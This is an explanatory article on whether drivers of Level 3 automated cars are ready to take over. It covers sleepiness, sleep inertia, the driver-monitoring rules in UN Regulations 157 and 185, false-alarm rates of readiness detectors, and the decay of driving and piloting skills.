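The scenario on the German motorway was also easy, and Weinbeer and colleagues described it as rather simple. Participants had rehearsed it twice and only had to steer away from brake lights that appeared on small displays. The dummy wheel had no effect on the car, so the researchers could not measure takeover quality.

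People can also compensate for tiredness with extra effort, though perhaps only briefly. If drivers do this, their performance should get worse once the emergency is over. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2021), in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, tested 61 participants in a simulator. When sleepy, the participants kept their lane and speed less steadily than when alert, and their driving got worse over a ten-minute manual drive. A test that ends when the driver touches the wheel would not detect this decline.

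Finally, average response times can hide a minority of drivers who respond slowly. In the experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, sleep-deprived drivers using automation took a mean of 3.2 seconds to switch the system off (standard deviation 2.1), compared with 2.4 seconds (standard deviation 0.9) for rested drivers after a long automated drive. About 30 per cent of the sleep-deprived drivers, only four or five people, accounted for the difference. If both groups' times followed lognormal distributions, about 5 per cent of the sleep-deprived drivers would take longer than 7 seconds, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the rested drivers. The share of these very late responses would be about sixty times as high, although the mean is only a third higher. An experiment with nine drivers would probably miss this increase.

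Tired drivers can often respond quickly to a loud alarm. There is much weaker evidence that they understand the traffic as quickly or drive well for the next ten minutes.

### Waking to a takeover request

A driver who has been asleep also faces sleep inertia, an impaired state after waking in which people feel groggy, think slowly and react late. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, it is worst immediately after waking, but studies disagree on whether it lasts for minutes or for up to two hours. It is more severe when people wake from deep sleep, have already lost sleep or wake in the early hours of the morning.

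Wörle and her colleagues tested how sleep affects takeovers in a series of simulator experiments. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated cars, reports that in an early experiment sleep slowed reactions by about three seconds, and 60 seconds appeared to be enough time for a takeover. Results were worse with less time. *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021) compared 31 drivers when alert and after waking from EEG-confirmed stable sleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors in taking over. Their lane-keeping was much worse for the first three minutes, or 6.5 km at 130 km/h. They also drove more slowly and held their speed less steadily for at least ten minutes.

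Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, broadly confirmed that people take over less well after waking from sleep, though their team overlapped with that of the earlier work. The 24 participants had slept about four hours the night before and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a reclined seat before a takeover request. They then had 30 seconds to respond. They made more driving errors after waking from sleep stages N2 or N3 than when they had already been awake, but their takeover times increased significantly only after waking from N1, the lightest stage.

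Surprisingly, light sleep delayed drivers most, though this may be partly due to chance, since only ten awakenings came from N1. Stress is another possible explanation. After N2 or N3, drivers' heart rates in the first half-minute after the takeover were about 9.5 beats per minute higher than when they had been awake before the request, but their brain recordings still showed the slow waves of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the body was responding to a demanding situation that the brain was not ready for. A driver in that state might act quickly but still make mistakes.

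The average takeover in this experiment took 16.4 seconds. Drivers probably spent some of that time raising the backrest, which started at 45 degrees, but a car designed to wait only ten seconds would already have begun its automatic stop.

People take far longer without time pressure. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap in a simulated Level 4 car and resume control when they chose. Over 33 drives, they took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. A car at 130 km/h covers 3.3 km in 1.5 minutes and 7.6 km in 3.5 minutes. As in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried takeovers, people may have taken longer than they needed.

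However, one experiment found that short naps did not affect takeovers or later driving, according to Wörle and Metz in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*. In their own simulator study, one drive took place after a short night's sleep, and heavy rain triggered a request to take over within 15 seconds. Observers recorded errors in 5 of the 13 takeovers by drivers who had been asleep, and in 11 of the 15 by drivers who had been awake.

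Sleep is unlikely to have improved their driving. Most of the sleepers belonged to a group who said they would be willing to sleep in such a car, and they may have been more confident or less prone to sleep inertia. One participant was a paramedic, used to being woken for duty. Wörle and Metz also counted light sleep as sleep and designed the takeovers to be non-critical. Their data give good reason to expect large differences between people, but they are weak evidence for letting anyone sleep in a Level 3 car.

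### A sleepy driver and one just woken

The experiment with 61 participants compared the same people when alert, when sleepy and just after EEG-confirmed sleep. Lane-keeping and speed-keeping were worse both when drivers were sleepy and just after waking. Over the ten-minute drive, lane-keeping recovered rapidly after sleep and speed-keeping tended to improve, but neither recovered when drivers were sleepy. Drivers also slowed down after waking, which gave them some margin for error, but they did not slow down when sleepy.

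A driver who has just woken is therefore a risk mainly at the handover and for a few minutes afterwards, while a sleepy driver becomes more dangerous the longer she drives. Waking a sleeping driver well before a planned exit gives sleep inertia time to fade. An early warning also gives a sleepy driver more time to look around, but it doesn't reduce her need for sleep. Regulation 157's sequence of request, response and manual driving includes no step to check whether a driver who took over promptly is fit to keep driving for another hour.

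Laboratory work suggests that drivers who steer steadily after waking may not have fully recovered. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, the effects of waking lasted well over two hours, and performance suffered more on easy tasks than on a demanding memory task. The experiment tested people after a night's sleep and did not involve driving, so the times may not apply to drivers waking from naps. But if demanding tasks are also less affected in driving, a driver might manage the takeover and then drift on the empty road afterwards.

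### Drivers asleep at Level 2 and Level 3

The best-known cases of drivers asleep in automated cars involve Level 2 systems. In July 2026, Carscoops' *A Tesla Driver Appears To Nap At 62 MPH* described a video of a woman slumped at the wheel on the Trans-Canada Highway, reportedly with two children in the back. Carscoops presumed the car had Tesla's supervised driving system but did not confirm it. Wörle and Metz note that such videos are often unverified. They also cite interviews with 103 users of a Level 2 system, 15 of whom said they had let their minds switch off or had been fatigued while using it, which does not mean they had slept.

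Even verified cases of drivers sleeping at Level 2 would be weak evidence of how often people will sleep in Level 3 cars. A Level 3 driver is allowed to sit still for an hour without watching the road, so she can fall asleep without first breaking any rule. Sleep is also less immediately dangerous than at Level 2, because the system is designed to alert her when she needs to take over.

The evidence for Level 3 comes from experiments. Wörle and Metz gave 30 people six drives of 30 to 90 minutes each in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants read the wording of the German law, which lets drivers turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over. EEG recordings from the two most monotonous drives showed that 14 of the 30 slept at least once. Wörle and Metz also cite an earlier test-track study in which 8 of 30 drivers fell asleep while using a Level 3 system.

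After the first drive, 17 of the 30 participants said they would sleep at least occasionally if they owned such a car. Eleven of the 17 knew that this was not allowed, three thought it was and three were unsure, so better instructions would inform only a minority of them. Participants who trusted the system more were more willing to sleep, and some said they would do so only after using the car for a while without trouble. This is a concern because reliable systems give drivers that experience.

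Neither figure measures how often drivers sleep on real roads. Nobody was in danger in the simulator, the system never failed, and one of the monotonous drives began at 6 a.m. after participants had slept no more than four hours. Stated intentions also depended on how the question was asked. In later interviews with 22 participants, only seven said they would sleep. Hua and colleagues list sleeping among the documented kinds of misuse, but nobody has yet measured how common it is among owners of Level 3 cars.

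### Tasks that keep drivers awake

The simplest way to counter passive fatigue is to give the driver something to do. In a simulator experiment that Weinbeer and colleagues describe, drowsiness during automated driving stayed level when drivers took part in a quiz but rose when they had no task. It also rose during manual driving, so a quiz may keep people more alert on a dull road than steering does.

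A task engaging enough to keep a driver awake also draws her attention from the road, which can delay and complicate the takeover. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggested a compromise called "controllable distraction", a task that the car can interrupt.

In the UDV report, tired drivers with no task took about as long to respond as alert drivers in an earlier experiment who were deeply absorbed in one, except in how soon they first looked at the road. If the delays are about equal, giving the driver a task is less risky, because the car can end a distraction by blanking the screen but cannot end sleepiness. A sleeping driver may also not respond at all, while a distracted one may take over late. However, the comparison is between separate experiments with about 15 people in each group, so the two delays could differ by a second or more.

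A task is also less useful to a driver who is short of sleep. It may hide her sleepiness for a while, but it doesn't reduce her need for sleep. In Wörle and Metz's experiment, participants were free to read or use their phones, and nearly half still slept. The kind of task probably matters too, because a quiz requires regular answers, while a film carries on whether or not anyone is watching. For a rested driver in the daytime, an interactive task on the car's own screen seems a reasonable choice, but it should not be a reason to start a long journey after four hours' sleep.

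### Breaks, manual driving and naps

UDV advised that drivers with nothing else to do should use Level 3 for no longer than 15 minutes at a time, because tiredness ratings rose significantly between 10 and 15 minutes. The advice assumes that the driver has to monitor the system or respond quickly to its signals, but Level 3 requires only the quick response. Following the advice would also add at least three handovers to an hour on the motorway, each with its own risks and a period of unsteady steering. A rule that lets the driver do something else avoids those handovers.

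Breaking up longer spells of automation with manual driving might still help against passive fatigue. Rested drivers in UDV's manual group stayed alert for about an hour, which suggests steering occupied them enough. But manual driving could be harmful for drivers who need sleep, since sleepy drivers got worse during ten minutes at the wheel. None of these experiments tested regular spells of manual driving as a remedy, so the benefit for rested drivers is an inference. A car that imposed such spells would first have to distinguish bored drivers from sleepy ones.

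Only sleep relieves sleepiness, and the safest place for a nap is a parked car. Even then, the driver should not set off as soon as she wakes. Tomzig and colleagues report that aviation guidelines recommend pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. They cite a 2011 Air Canada incident that injured seven passengers. The first officer had gone back to work less than a minute after waking, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

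Napping in a moving car requires a Level 4 system. A Level 3 car could wake its driver five minutes before a planned exit, but it cannot give that much warning of a load that has just fallen from a lorry. In *A Model of Driver Readiness After Sleep*, Hild, Lerch and Diederichs (2026) propose that future cars distinguish four driver states: ready to drive, relaxing, sleeping and affected by sleep inertia. The last category is useful because a driver with open eyes and both hands on the wheel may still need several minutes before she can drive well.

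Limiting naps to 20 minutes to avoid deep sleep would not remove the problem. In the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, the sleep stage people woke from affected their later driving, but the length of the nap made little difference. Of the 47 awakenings from sleep, three were from deep sleep (N3) and 34 were from N2, a lighter stage that was still enough to cause errors. Tomzig and colleagues concluded that drivers should not be woken from N2 or N3 to take over, or should at least be given time to recover first. To follow that advice, a car would have to recognise the driver's sleep stage, which in these experiments required electrodes on the scalp.

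## Detecting whether a driver is ready

Production cars have to monitor the driver with unobtrusive sensors rather than scalp electrodes. They can use signals such as weight on the seat, a fastened seat belt, touch on the controls and a camera's view of the face. These signals show fairly well whether the driver is in the seat and awake, but they are much weaker evidence that the driver could take over and drive safely.

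### Present, available, attentive and ready

A driver is *present* if she is in the driving seat with her belt fastened. She is *available* if the car's sensors show that she can respond to a takeover request. Someone engrossed in a tablet can pass this regulatory test. She is *attentive* if her mind is on the driving situation. She is *ready* if she could, at that moment, take over in time and drive safely.

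| Driver | Present | Available | Attentive | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a tablet | Yes | Yes | No | For a planned exit, probably; for a sudden event, doubtful |
| Awake, facing forward, lost in thought | Yes | Yes | No, though her gaze suggests it | Uncertain |
| Just woken, eyes on the road | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not |
| Asleep | Yes | No, once the car detects it | No | No |

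The driver who is lost in thought is the hardest to classify from outside, because she still blinks, shifts in her seat and looks through the windscreen, so she appears attentive on camera. Systems that check attention rely mainly on gaze. UN Regulation 183, for example, covers systems that warn a driver when her eyes have been off the driving task for too long, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). Such a system would not warn the driver who is lost in thought, because her eyes are on the road, even though she may not know that a lorry has pulled alongside.

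A driver who looks ahead while her mind wanders is doing nothing wrong in a Level 3 car, since the system needs no supervision. Her readiness depends on how quickly she can turn her attention to the road when the takeover request sounds. She will probably respond faster than a driver who is reading a tablet, because her hands are free and her eyes already face forward. But even if she grips the wheel and steers at once, she may not have taken in the traffic.

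### What Regulation 157 checks

UN Regulation 157 requires every car with an automated lane keeping system to monitor whether the driver is present and available. The driver can switch the system on only after the car has confirmed both, and the car keeps checking while it drives. A seat sensor and a buckle switch can easily establish presence.

The regulation requires the system to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each shown her to be available within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are use of a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify their number and combination with documented evidence. It may shorten the 30-second interval but not lengthen it, and the system may judge the driver unavailable at any time.

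When the driver fails this test, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. The warning continues until the driver responds appropriately or the car issues a takeover request, which it must do if the warning has lasted 15 seconds. The car must also give this warning when it can monitor fewer than two criteria, so low sun on the camera or a tablet held in front of the face can set off the same warning as sleep.

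The choice of criteria affects both kinds of error. Suppose each criterion wrongly fails an awake driver in 5 per cent of checks and wrongly passes a sleeping one in 10 per cent, and that these errors are independent. A car that monitors only two criteria judges the driver awake if both are met, while a car that monitors three does so if at least two are met.

| Criteria monitored | Awake driver fails the check | Sleeping driver passes the check |
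|---|---|---|
| Two, both needed | 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% | 0.10² = 1.0% |
| Three, any two enough | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Adding a third criterion cuts false warnings by more than 90% but nearly triples the chance of missing a sleeping driver. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Sunglasses, for example, can hide both blinking and eye closure, so two criteria that depend on the same camera are less useful than two that don't.

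### A driver who falls asleep

Suppose the driver blinks and moves her head one last time and then falls asleep. If every step runs to its limit, the car takes 30 seconds to count her as unavailable, warns her for 15 seconds and issues a takeover request. It may begin the automatic stop 10 seconds later at the earliest:

30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds

| Stage | Time since her last signs | Distance at 130 km/h |
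|---|---|---|
| Last signs of availability | 0 s | 0 m |
| Warning begins | 30 s | 1,083 m |
| Takeover request | 45 s | 1,625 m |
| Automatic stop may begin | 55 s | 1,986 m |
| Standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 64 s | 2,149 m |

The total can be longer or shorter than 55 seconds. A manufacturer may extend the last step. If a camera detects closed eyes, the system can count the driver as unavailable within a few seconds and issue the request without waiting for the warning to finish. The 30 seconds also start from the older of the two signs. If the driver last moved her head 20 seconds before her last blink, and the car has no other criterion to use, the warning begins 10 seconds after the blink.

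During the two kilometres it travels with a sleeping driver, the car is still driving itself within its limits. The risk is that something else requires a takeover in the meantime. If the car detects roadworks 20 seconds after she falls asleep, it issues a takeover request at once, while it still classifies her as available. Her safety then depends on the alarm waking her or on the automatic stop.

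These limits at least mean that the car should try to wake the driver early. She has probably not got beyond light sleep within 45 seconds. But in the nap experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, light sleep delayed drivers the most, though this may have been due to chance.

The test is less likely to detect a driver who is struggling to stay awake than one who has fallen asleep. Between long eye closures like those in the German motorway study, a drowsy driver may blink and move her head often enough to show two signs of availability every 30 seconds for an hour. A manufacturer can set a stricter test, for example by counting long eye closures against the driver, but the 30-second rule alone does not require this.

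The warning has a similar weakness. If the dozing driver stirs, looks up and moves her head, that may count as an appropriate action and end the warning. She can then doze off again, and the availability rules set no limit on how often this may happen. If she responds to the takeover request by taking the wheel, the car has handed the driving to someone it classed as unavailable seconds earlier. Sleepy drivers get worse the longer they drive, so calling her back may replace the danger of an unavailable driver with the danger of a sleepy one at the wheel.

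### How Regulation 185 differs

Regulation 157 gives manufacturers a 30-second limit to meet. Regulation 185 relies mainly on a safety case, so a manufacturer would have to justify its own monitoring method.

The newer regulation also separates availability from engagement. While the car drives, the fallback user has to be available to take over as driver. She has to be "suitably engaged" only during the handover, and the test for this is based on gaze and apparently on contact with the wheel. Regulation 157 makes a comparable distinction, since passing the availability test is not enough to end a takeover request.

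A gaze check depends on which areas count as relevant to driving. A proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listed seven zones: the windscreen, the two side windows, the inside mirror, the two outside mirrors and the instrument display. Under its proposed guidance, looking at one zone might be enough in some situations, while others would require looking at several. Where one zone was enough, a driver who looked only at the speedometer might pass. GlobalAutoRegs records that in May drafters changed the gaze criterion from "a" relevant area to "the" relevant area.

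The governments and road safety group that requested changes in October want the criterion to allow for gaze at several areas rather than one. That suits a careful driver, who has to check the mirrors as well as the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would also stop requiring the driver to touch the wheel and instead require the driver to be physically in a position to operate the controls. A hand on the wheel is easy to sense, but a driver can keep one there out of habit or while the seat is still reclined.

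A driver who is lost in thought would pass all of these tests once she took the wheel, because her eyes would be on the windscreen, her hand in place and her posture upright. The one proposed criterion that might reveal her inattention is an appropriate response to the handover, because it concerns her actions rather than her appearance. Even so, she could respond appropriately to the alarm without having understood the traffic.

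Under another proposed change, when a driver asks for control, cars with some systems would begin the handover only if they could assess the driver as available. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, the driver can always override the system. The change would prevent a half-asleep driver from taking over on impulse, but a faulty camera could delay a driver who is wide awake and has seen something the car has not. The sponsors say the change clarifies the text, which readers could take to mean that the car must begin a handover whenever the driver asks.

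### What cameras and body sensors measure

Software uses images from a camera aimed at the driver's face to estimate where she is looking, how her head is turned, how often she blinks and how long her eyelids stay shut. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which drivers who had looked more at the road before a takeover were more aware of the situation and better prepared.

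Sensors on the body can pick up changes that are invisible on the face. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, which happens when a person is aroused or under stress. Researchers separate its slow background level from the brief peaks that follow particular events. Heart sensors measure the rate and also how much the interval between beats varies. A common measure of this variation is the root mean square of successive differences:

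RMSSD = √[ Σ(*I*ᵢ₊₁ − *I*ᵢ)² / (*N* − 1) ]

where *I*ᵢ is the *i*-th interval between beats and *N* is the number of intervals. For intervals of 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −40 and 50, and the RMSSD is about 47 milliseconds. Mental effort and stress tend to lower it. But a stressful telephone call and an alarming lorry can affect the heart and skin in much the same way, so these signals show that something has changed without identifying what.

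Brain measurements reflect a driver's mental state more directly. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead and uses the light that returns to estimate blood oxygen levels in the front of the brain. It requires a sensor pad across the forehead, which few drivers would wear for everyday driving.

Steering and lane-keeping reveal a lot about a person driving manually, but they cannot show whether a driver is ready for a Level 3 takeover, because the car does both until the driver has control. By then it is too late to decide whether to hand it over.

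Collecting usable data is a problem even in the laboratory. Azimi and colleagues tested 38 participants in a simulator. The wrist sensor failed to record data from four of them during the relevant part of the study, and the team discarded brain recordings from nine because of a procedural mistake. A car would have to collect usable data on every journey, with no researcher to fit the equipment.

### From signals to a prediction

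A rise in skin conductance alone doesn't show how a driver will drive, so researchers train computer models to predict takeover performance from such signals. In an experiment, they record the signals for some seconds before each takeover request. They reduce each recording to a set of numbers, such as the average heart rate or the share of time spent looking at the road, and score the takeover that followed. The model then learns which numbers are associated with good and bad takeovers. For a fair test, it has to predict takeovers that were not in its training data, preferably by drivers who were not in it either.

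Han, Liu and colleagues took this approach in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They tested 32 people, with an average age of 26, in a fixed-base simulator with three screens. The participants played Tetris while the Level 3 car drove, and took over several times when the car reached its limits. The researchers recorded gaze, pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate, and compared several kinds of model.

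The most accurate model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Predictions were most accurate with the last 9 to 14 seconds of data before the takeover, and the random forest did best with 11 seconds. Skin conductance was the most important signal, followed by heart rate. Han and colleagues also saw great potential in models that adapt to an individual driver, which makes sense because resting heart rate and sweating differ widely between people.

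Their summary of the findings ranks the models and signals but gives no accuracy figures, so even the best model may be too inaccurate to use in a car. The game may also have affected the ranking of signals. Tetris kept everyone's eyes off the road, so gaze probably varied too little to distinguish good takeovers from bad ones. Gaze might have mattered more among drivers who were free to look up.

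A smaller experiment in the same project tried to help drivers instead of assessing them. When another car was about to enter the blind spot during a takeover, a red box appeared around the side mirror for four seconds. Drivers were less likely to collide with this second hazard when the box flashed five times a second. The result is tentative because there were only 12 participants, but such a cue has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of the driver's state.

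In a July 2026 study by Azimi and colleagues, each participant was meant to take over in six conditions, which combined two hazards with three activities. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle in the left lane. Before taking over, the driver had no task, held a conversation, or did a memory task that involved comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

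The hazard affected drivers' responses far more than the activity did. With no task, drivers needed an estimated 15.1 seconds from their first control input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crash. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crash. Conversation and the memory task each changed the time to clear the pedestrian by less than half a second, and neither difference was statistically significant.

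A driver's state may still matter. Both tasks, talking and memorising, left the eyes and hands free, so the results don't show how using a tablet would affect a takeover. The measured time also began with the driver's first input, which leaves out any delay in responding to the request, and the estimates are imprecise enough that either task could have changed the time by two seconds. The tasks did affect braking at the crash, where drivers who had been doing either one slowed by roughly 5 to 6 m/s less in total than those with no task. It is unclear whether they drove more smoothly or responded more weakly.

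The body signals were also hard to interpret. Participants had fewer brief peaks in skin conductance during the tasks than with nothing to do, although mental effort is supposed to increase arousal. But the number of peaks per minute did not change significantly, so the lower counts may only reflect shorter recordings. Drivers also rated the memory-task trials as less mentally demanding than the trials with no task. A model that treated few peaks as a sign of low mental effort, or of high effort, could easily be wrong.

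Azimi and colleagues compared averages between conditions, so their experiment does not give an accuracy figure for a detector either. It mainly implies that readiness depends on the event the driver has to handle. The same person in the same state may cope with a stationary car but struggle with a pedestrian, and sensors inside the cabin cannot detect which is coming. A useful prediction would have to combine the driver's state with the traffic outside, but much of the information about traffic in an unplanned event is available only once the event begins. Spare capacity reflects both, but Liang and colleagues measured it by asking drivers afterwards.

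### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if drivers are rarely unready. Suppose drivers are unready in 2 per cent of the minutes they spend in automated mode, and a detector raises an alarm in 90 per cent of unready minutes (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95 per cent of ready minutes (its specificity). About 73 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

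In 10,000 minutes, 200 are unready and the detector catches 180 of them. The other 9,800 minutes are ready, but it raises an alarm in 5 per cent of these too, which makes 490 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

This driver would get about four alarms in an hour of driving, three of them false. The result depends heavily on the assumed 2 per cent.

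| Share of minutes that are unready | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

The last row resembles an experiment in which researchers make participants drowsy or distracted half the time. A detector that looks excellent in that experiment could still give false alarms on the road nearly three times out of four. More of its alarms would be correct late at night, when more drivers are sleepy, than during a morning commute.

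Better sensitivity would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught every unready minute, only 29 per cent of its alarms would be right. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 per cent instead would increase the figure to 65 per cent, because false alarms come from the ready minutes, of which there are many. The car could also wait for two alarms in a row before acting. This would delay its response, but it would filter out brief errors, such as a misread blink, though not lasting ones, such as those caused by sunglasses.

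The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. The driver is unready in only 20 of the 9,330 minutes without an alarm, or about 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of all minutes. If takeover requests came at random, and if every alarm either made the driver ready again or led to a safe stop, about one request in 500 would reach an unready driver instead of one in 50. That would be a gain, but the second condition is optimistic because an alarm cannot cure sleepiness.

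### What false alarms do to drivers

A driver who gets three false alarms an hour has good reason to stop taking them seriously. People respond more slowly to an alarm that is often wrong, or ignore it, which human-factors specialists call the cry-wolf effect. The driver may also dismiss some correct alarms, because drivers can overestimate their own readiness, as those in the Macquarie University experiment did.

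A driver may learn to silence the warning without thinking. If a nod or a touch of the wheel is enough, she can do it without looking up from her film, and the movement no longer shows that she is alert. Some drivers will try to defeat the monitoring altogether. Covering the camera should not work under Regulation 157, because the car must warn the driver when it cannot monitor two criteria, but a determined driver may find another method that works.

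The greater danger is that she also comes to distrust takeover requests. If the availability warning and the takeover request sound alike, she may take a request prompted by roadworks as another false warning about her posture. Regulation 157 requires the availability warning to be distinctive, which should help her tell them apart. But a false warning that lasts 15 seconds leads to a real takeover request. She then has to resume driving when nothing on the road requires it, which exposes her to the risks of a handover and teaches her that takeover requests can be unnecessary too.

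False alarms bother the driver less when she can dismiss them easily. Answering a quiet prompt by pressing a button takes her a second and confirms that she is awake, whether or not the detector was right. A car could therefore respond to weak evidence with such a prompt and issue a takeover request only if the driver does not answer. Too many prompts would still annoy her, and an answer given by reflex proves little, so even this approach needs a detector that is rarely wrong about alert drivers.

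## Keeping the skill to drive

A driver who is alert and holding the wheel can still drive badly because she is out of practice, and no sensor in the cabin measures that. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. A Level 3 car could cause it by driving on the roads where its owner would otherwise practise.

Driving skill has at least three parts. Vehicle control is steering, braking, and keeping to a lane and a speed. Hazard anticipation is noticing early signs of trouble, such as brake lights far ahead or a van closing on a slow lorry. Decision-making is choosing whether to brake, change lane or do nothing. These parts may fade at different rates.

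### Which skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, left it alone for a time and then took another test. They expressed the change as an effect size:

*d* = (mean score after the gap − mean score just after training) / standard deviation

A negative *d* means a loss. There was almost none within a day of training, but after more than a year *d* was about −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person after the gap does worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. The paper describes it as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound smaller than it is. The −1.4 is a rough estimate, since only three results cover gaps of more than a year and the paper's own table puts the loss nearer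 −1.3. Losses also did not grow steadily with time. They averaged −0.65 after one to three months, −1.39 after three to six, and −1.03 after six to twelve.

The kind of task and the way researchers tested it made a difference:

| Task or test | Mean *d* |
|---|---|
| Physical task | −0.75 |
| Cognitive task | −1.15 |
| Scored on speed | −0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | −1.00 |
| Tested in the same conditions as training | −0.94 |
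| Tested in different conditions | −2.07 |

Arthur and colleagues classed tasks that need strength or coordination as physical, and tasks that need perception, problem-solving or decisions as cognitive. Vehicle control is closer to the physical tasks, while anticipation and decision-making are closer to the cognitive ones. A driver who is out of practice should therefore lose less of her ability to steer than of her ability to anticipate and make decisions.

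That prediction is based on other tasks that only loosely resemble driving. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, which are important for spotting hazards. Steering is a continuous task, and people lost more skill on continuous tasks (−1.04) than on fixed sequences such as preflight checks (−0.71), contrary to earlier reviews. Arthur and colleagues suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their data were cognitive. The figure for testing in different conditions comes from only four results.

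A newer and much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), analysed 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component. People who did not use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If driving follows the same pattern, a driver out of practice would still respond quickly to a takeover request but handle the car less precisely, and an experiment that recorded only takeover time would miss most of the loss.

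These rates are too pessimistic for most drivers. They describe people who stopped practising altogether, and 88 per cent of the data in the 1998 review came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects from workplace-relevant training, found an average loss of only −0.38, with no clear linear link between the loss and the length of the gap.

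### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a closer parallel than people who have stopped practising a skill, because pilots keep flying while automation does most of the flying work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. They flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with various parts of the automation switched off. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks when asked but offered no advice.

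The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During the arrival, they did not stray from their assigned courses, heights and speeds significantly more often by hand than on autopilot. They flew the approach only by hand, and turning off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, made no significant difference. Yet only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The pilots were weakest on the missed approach, when the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. There, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two manual conditions and on 2 of 32 in the other.

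Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, pilots had to use charts and radio beacons to work out where they were and what came next, which none of them had been practising. They could still tune and fly to a beacon, but they lost track of the plan. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

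The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what it was. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

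Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills in use by following what the automation is doing, and lose them otherwise. The correlations fit that account, but they would also appear if some pilots were less attentive in general.

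A larger problem is that nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they spent years flying with automation. The experiment measured only their skill at the time, and the researchers inferred a decline from the pilots' reports that their early training had been thorough. Navigating by beacon may also just be harder than holding an altitude.

Hand-flying skill may also be less durable than it looked. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and reported in its subtitle that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". This is closer to what Bainbridge expected of physical skills. The experiment had about eight times as many pilots as the 16 Casner and colleagues tested, so it could also detect smaller losses. Even they described the hand-flying as somewhat rusty and recommended more practice.

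### From the cockpit to the car

The argument from pilots to drivers assumes that the two are alike in the ways that affect skill. They differ in at least five.

| | Airline pilot | Driver of a Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Long, to a high standard | Short, with much of the skill acquired after the test |
| Checks | Regular, with limits on time away from flying | Usually none after the driving test |
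| Crew | A second pilot | Nobody else at the controls |
| Time to respond | Often minutes | Often seconds |
| Practice that remains | Little flying without aids | Ordinary driving on other roads |

The pilots' result is optimistic for drivers, who have less training. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings assume a pilot had mastered the skill, and a driver who passed her test last spring has not mastered motorway driving. Drivers also face looser rules on recent practice. In the United States, pilots who have not flown for six months may no longer fly on instruments, but a driver can go back on the motorway after five years without driving.

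Regular checks may help less than they appear to. The pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training handled the three faults no better than the other pilots, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

The copilot in the simulator was told not to help, so the pilots were in effect alone with the problem, as a driver is, and the presence of a crew matters less to this comparison. On a real flight, a second person could notice the wrong heading.

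Drivers have less time to recover than pilots, which makes their task harder. A pilot who loses her place in a procedure can often take a minute to find it, while a driver may have to choose a lane within a few seconds of looking up. But the driver's problem is usually simpler, because she does not have to calculate a position or compare altimeters and can see most of what she needs to know through the windows.

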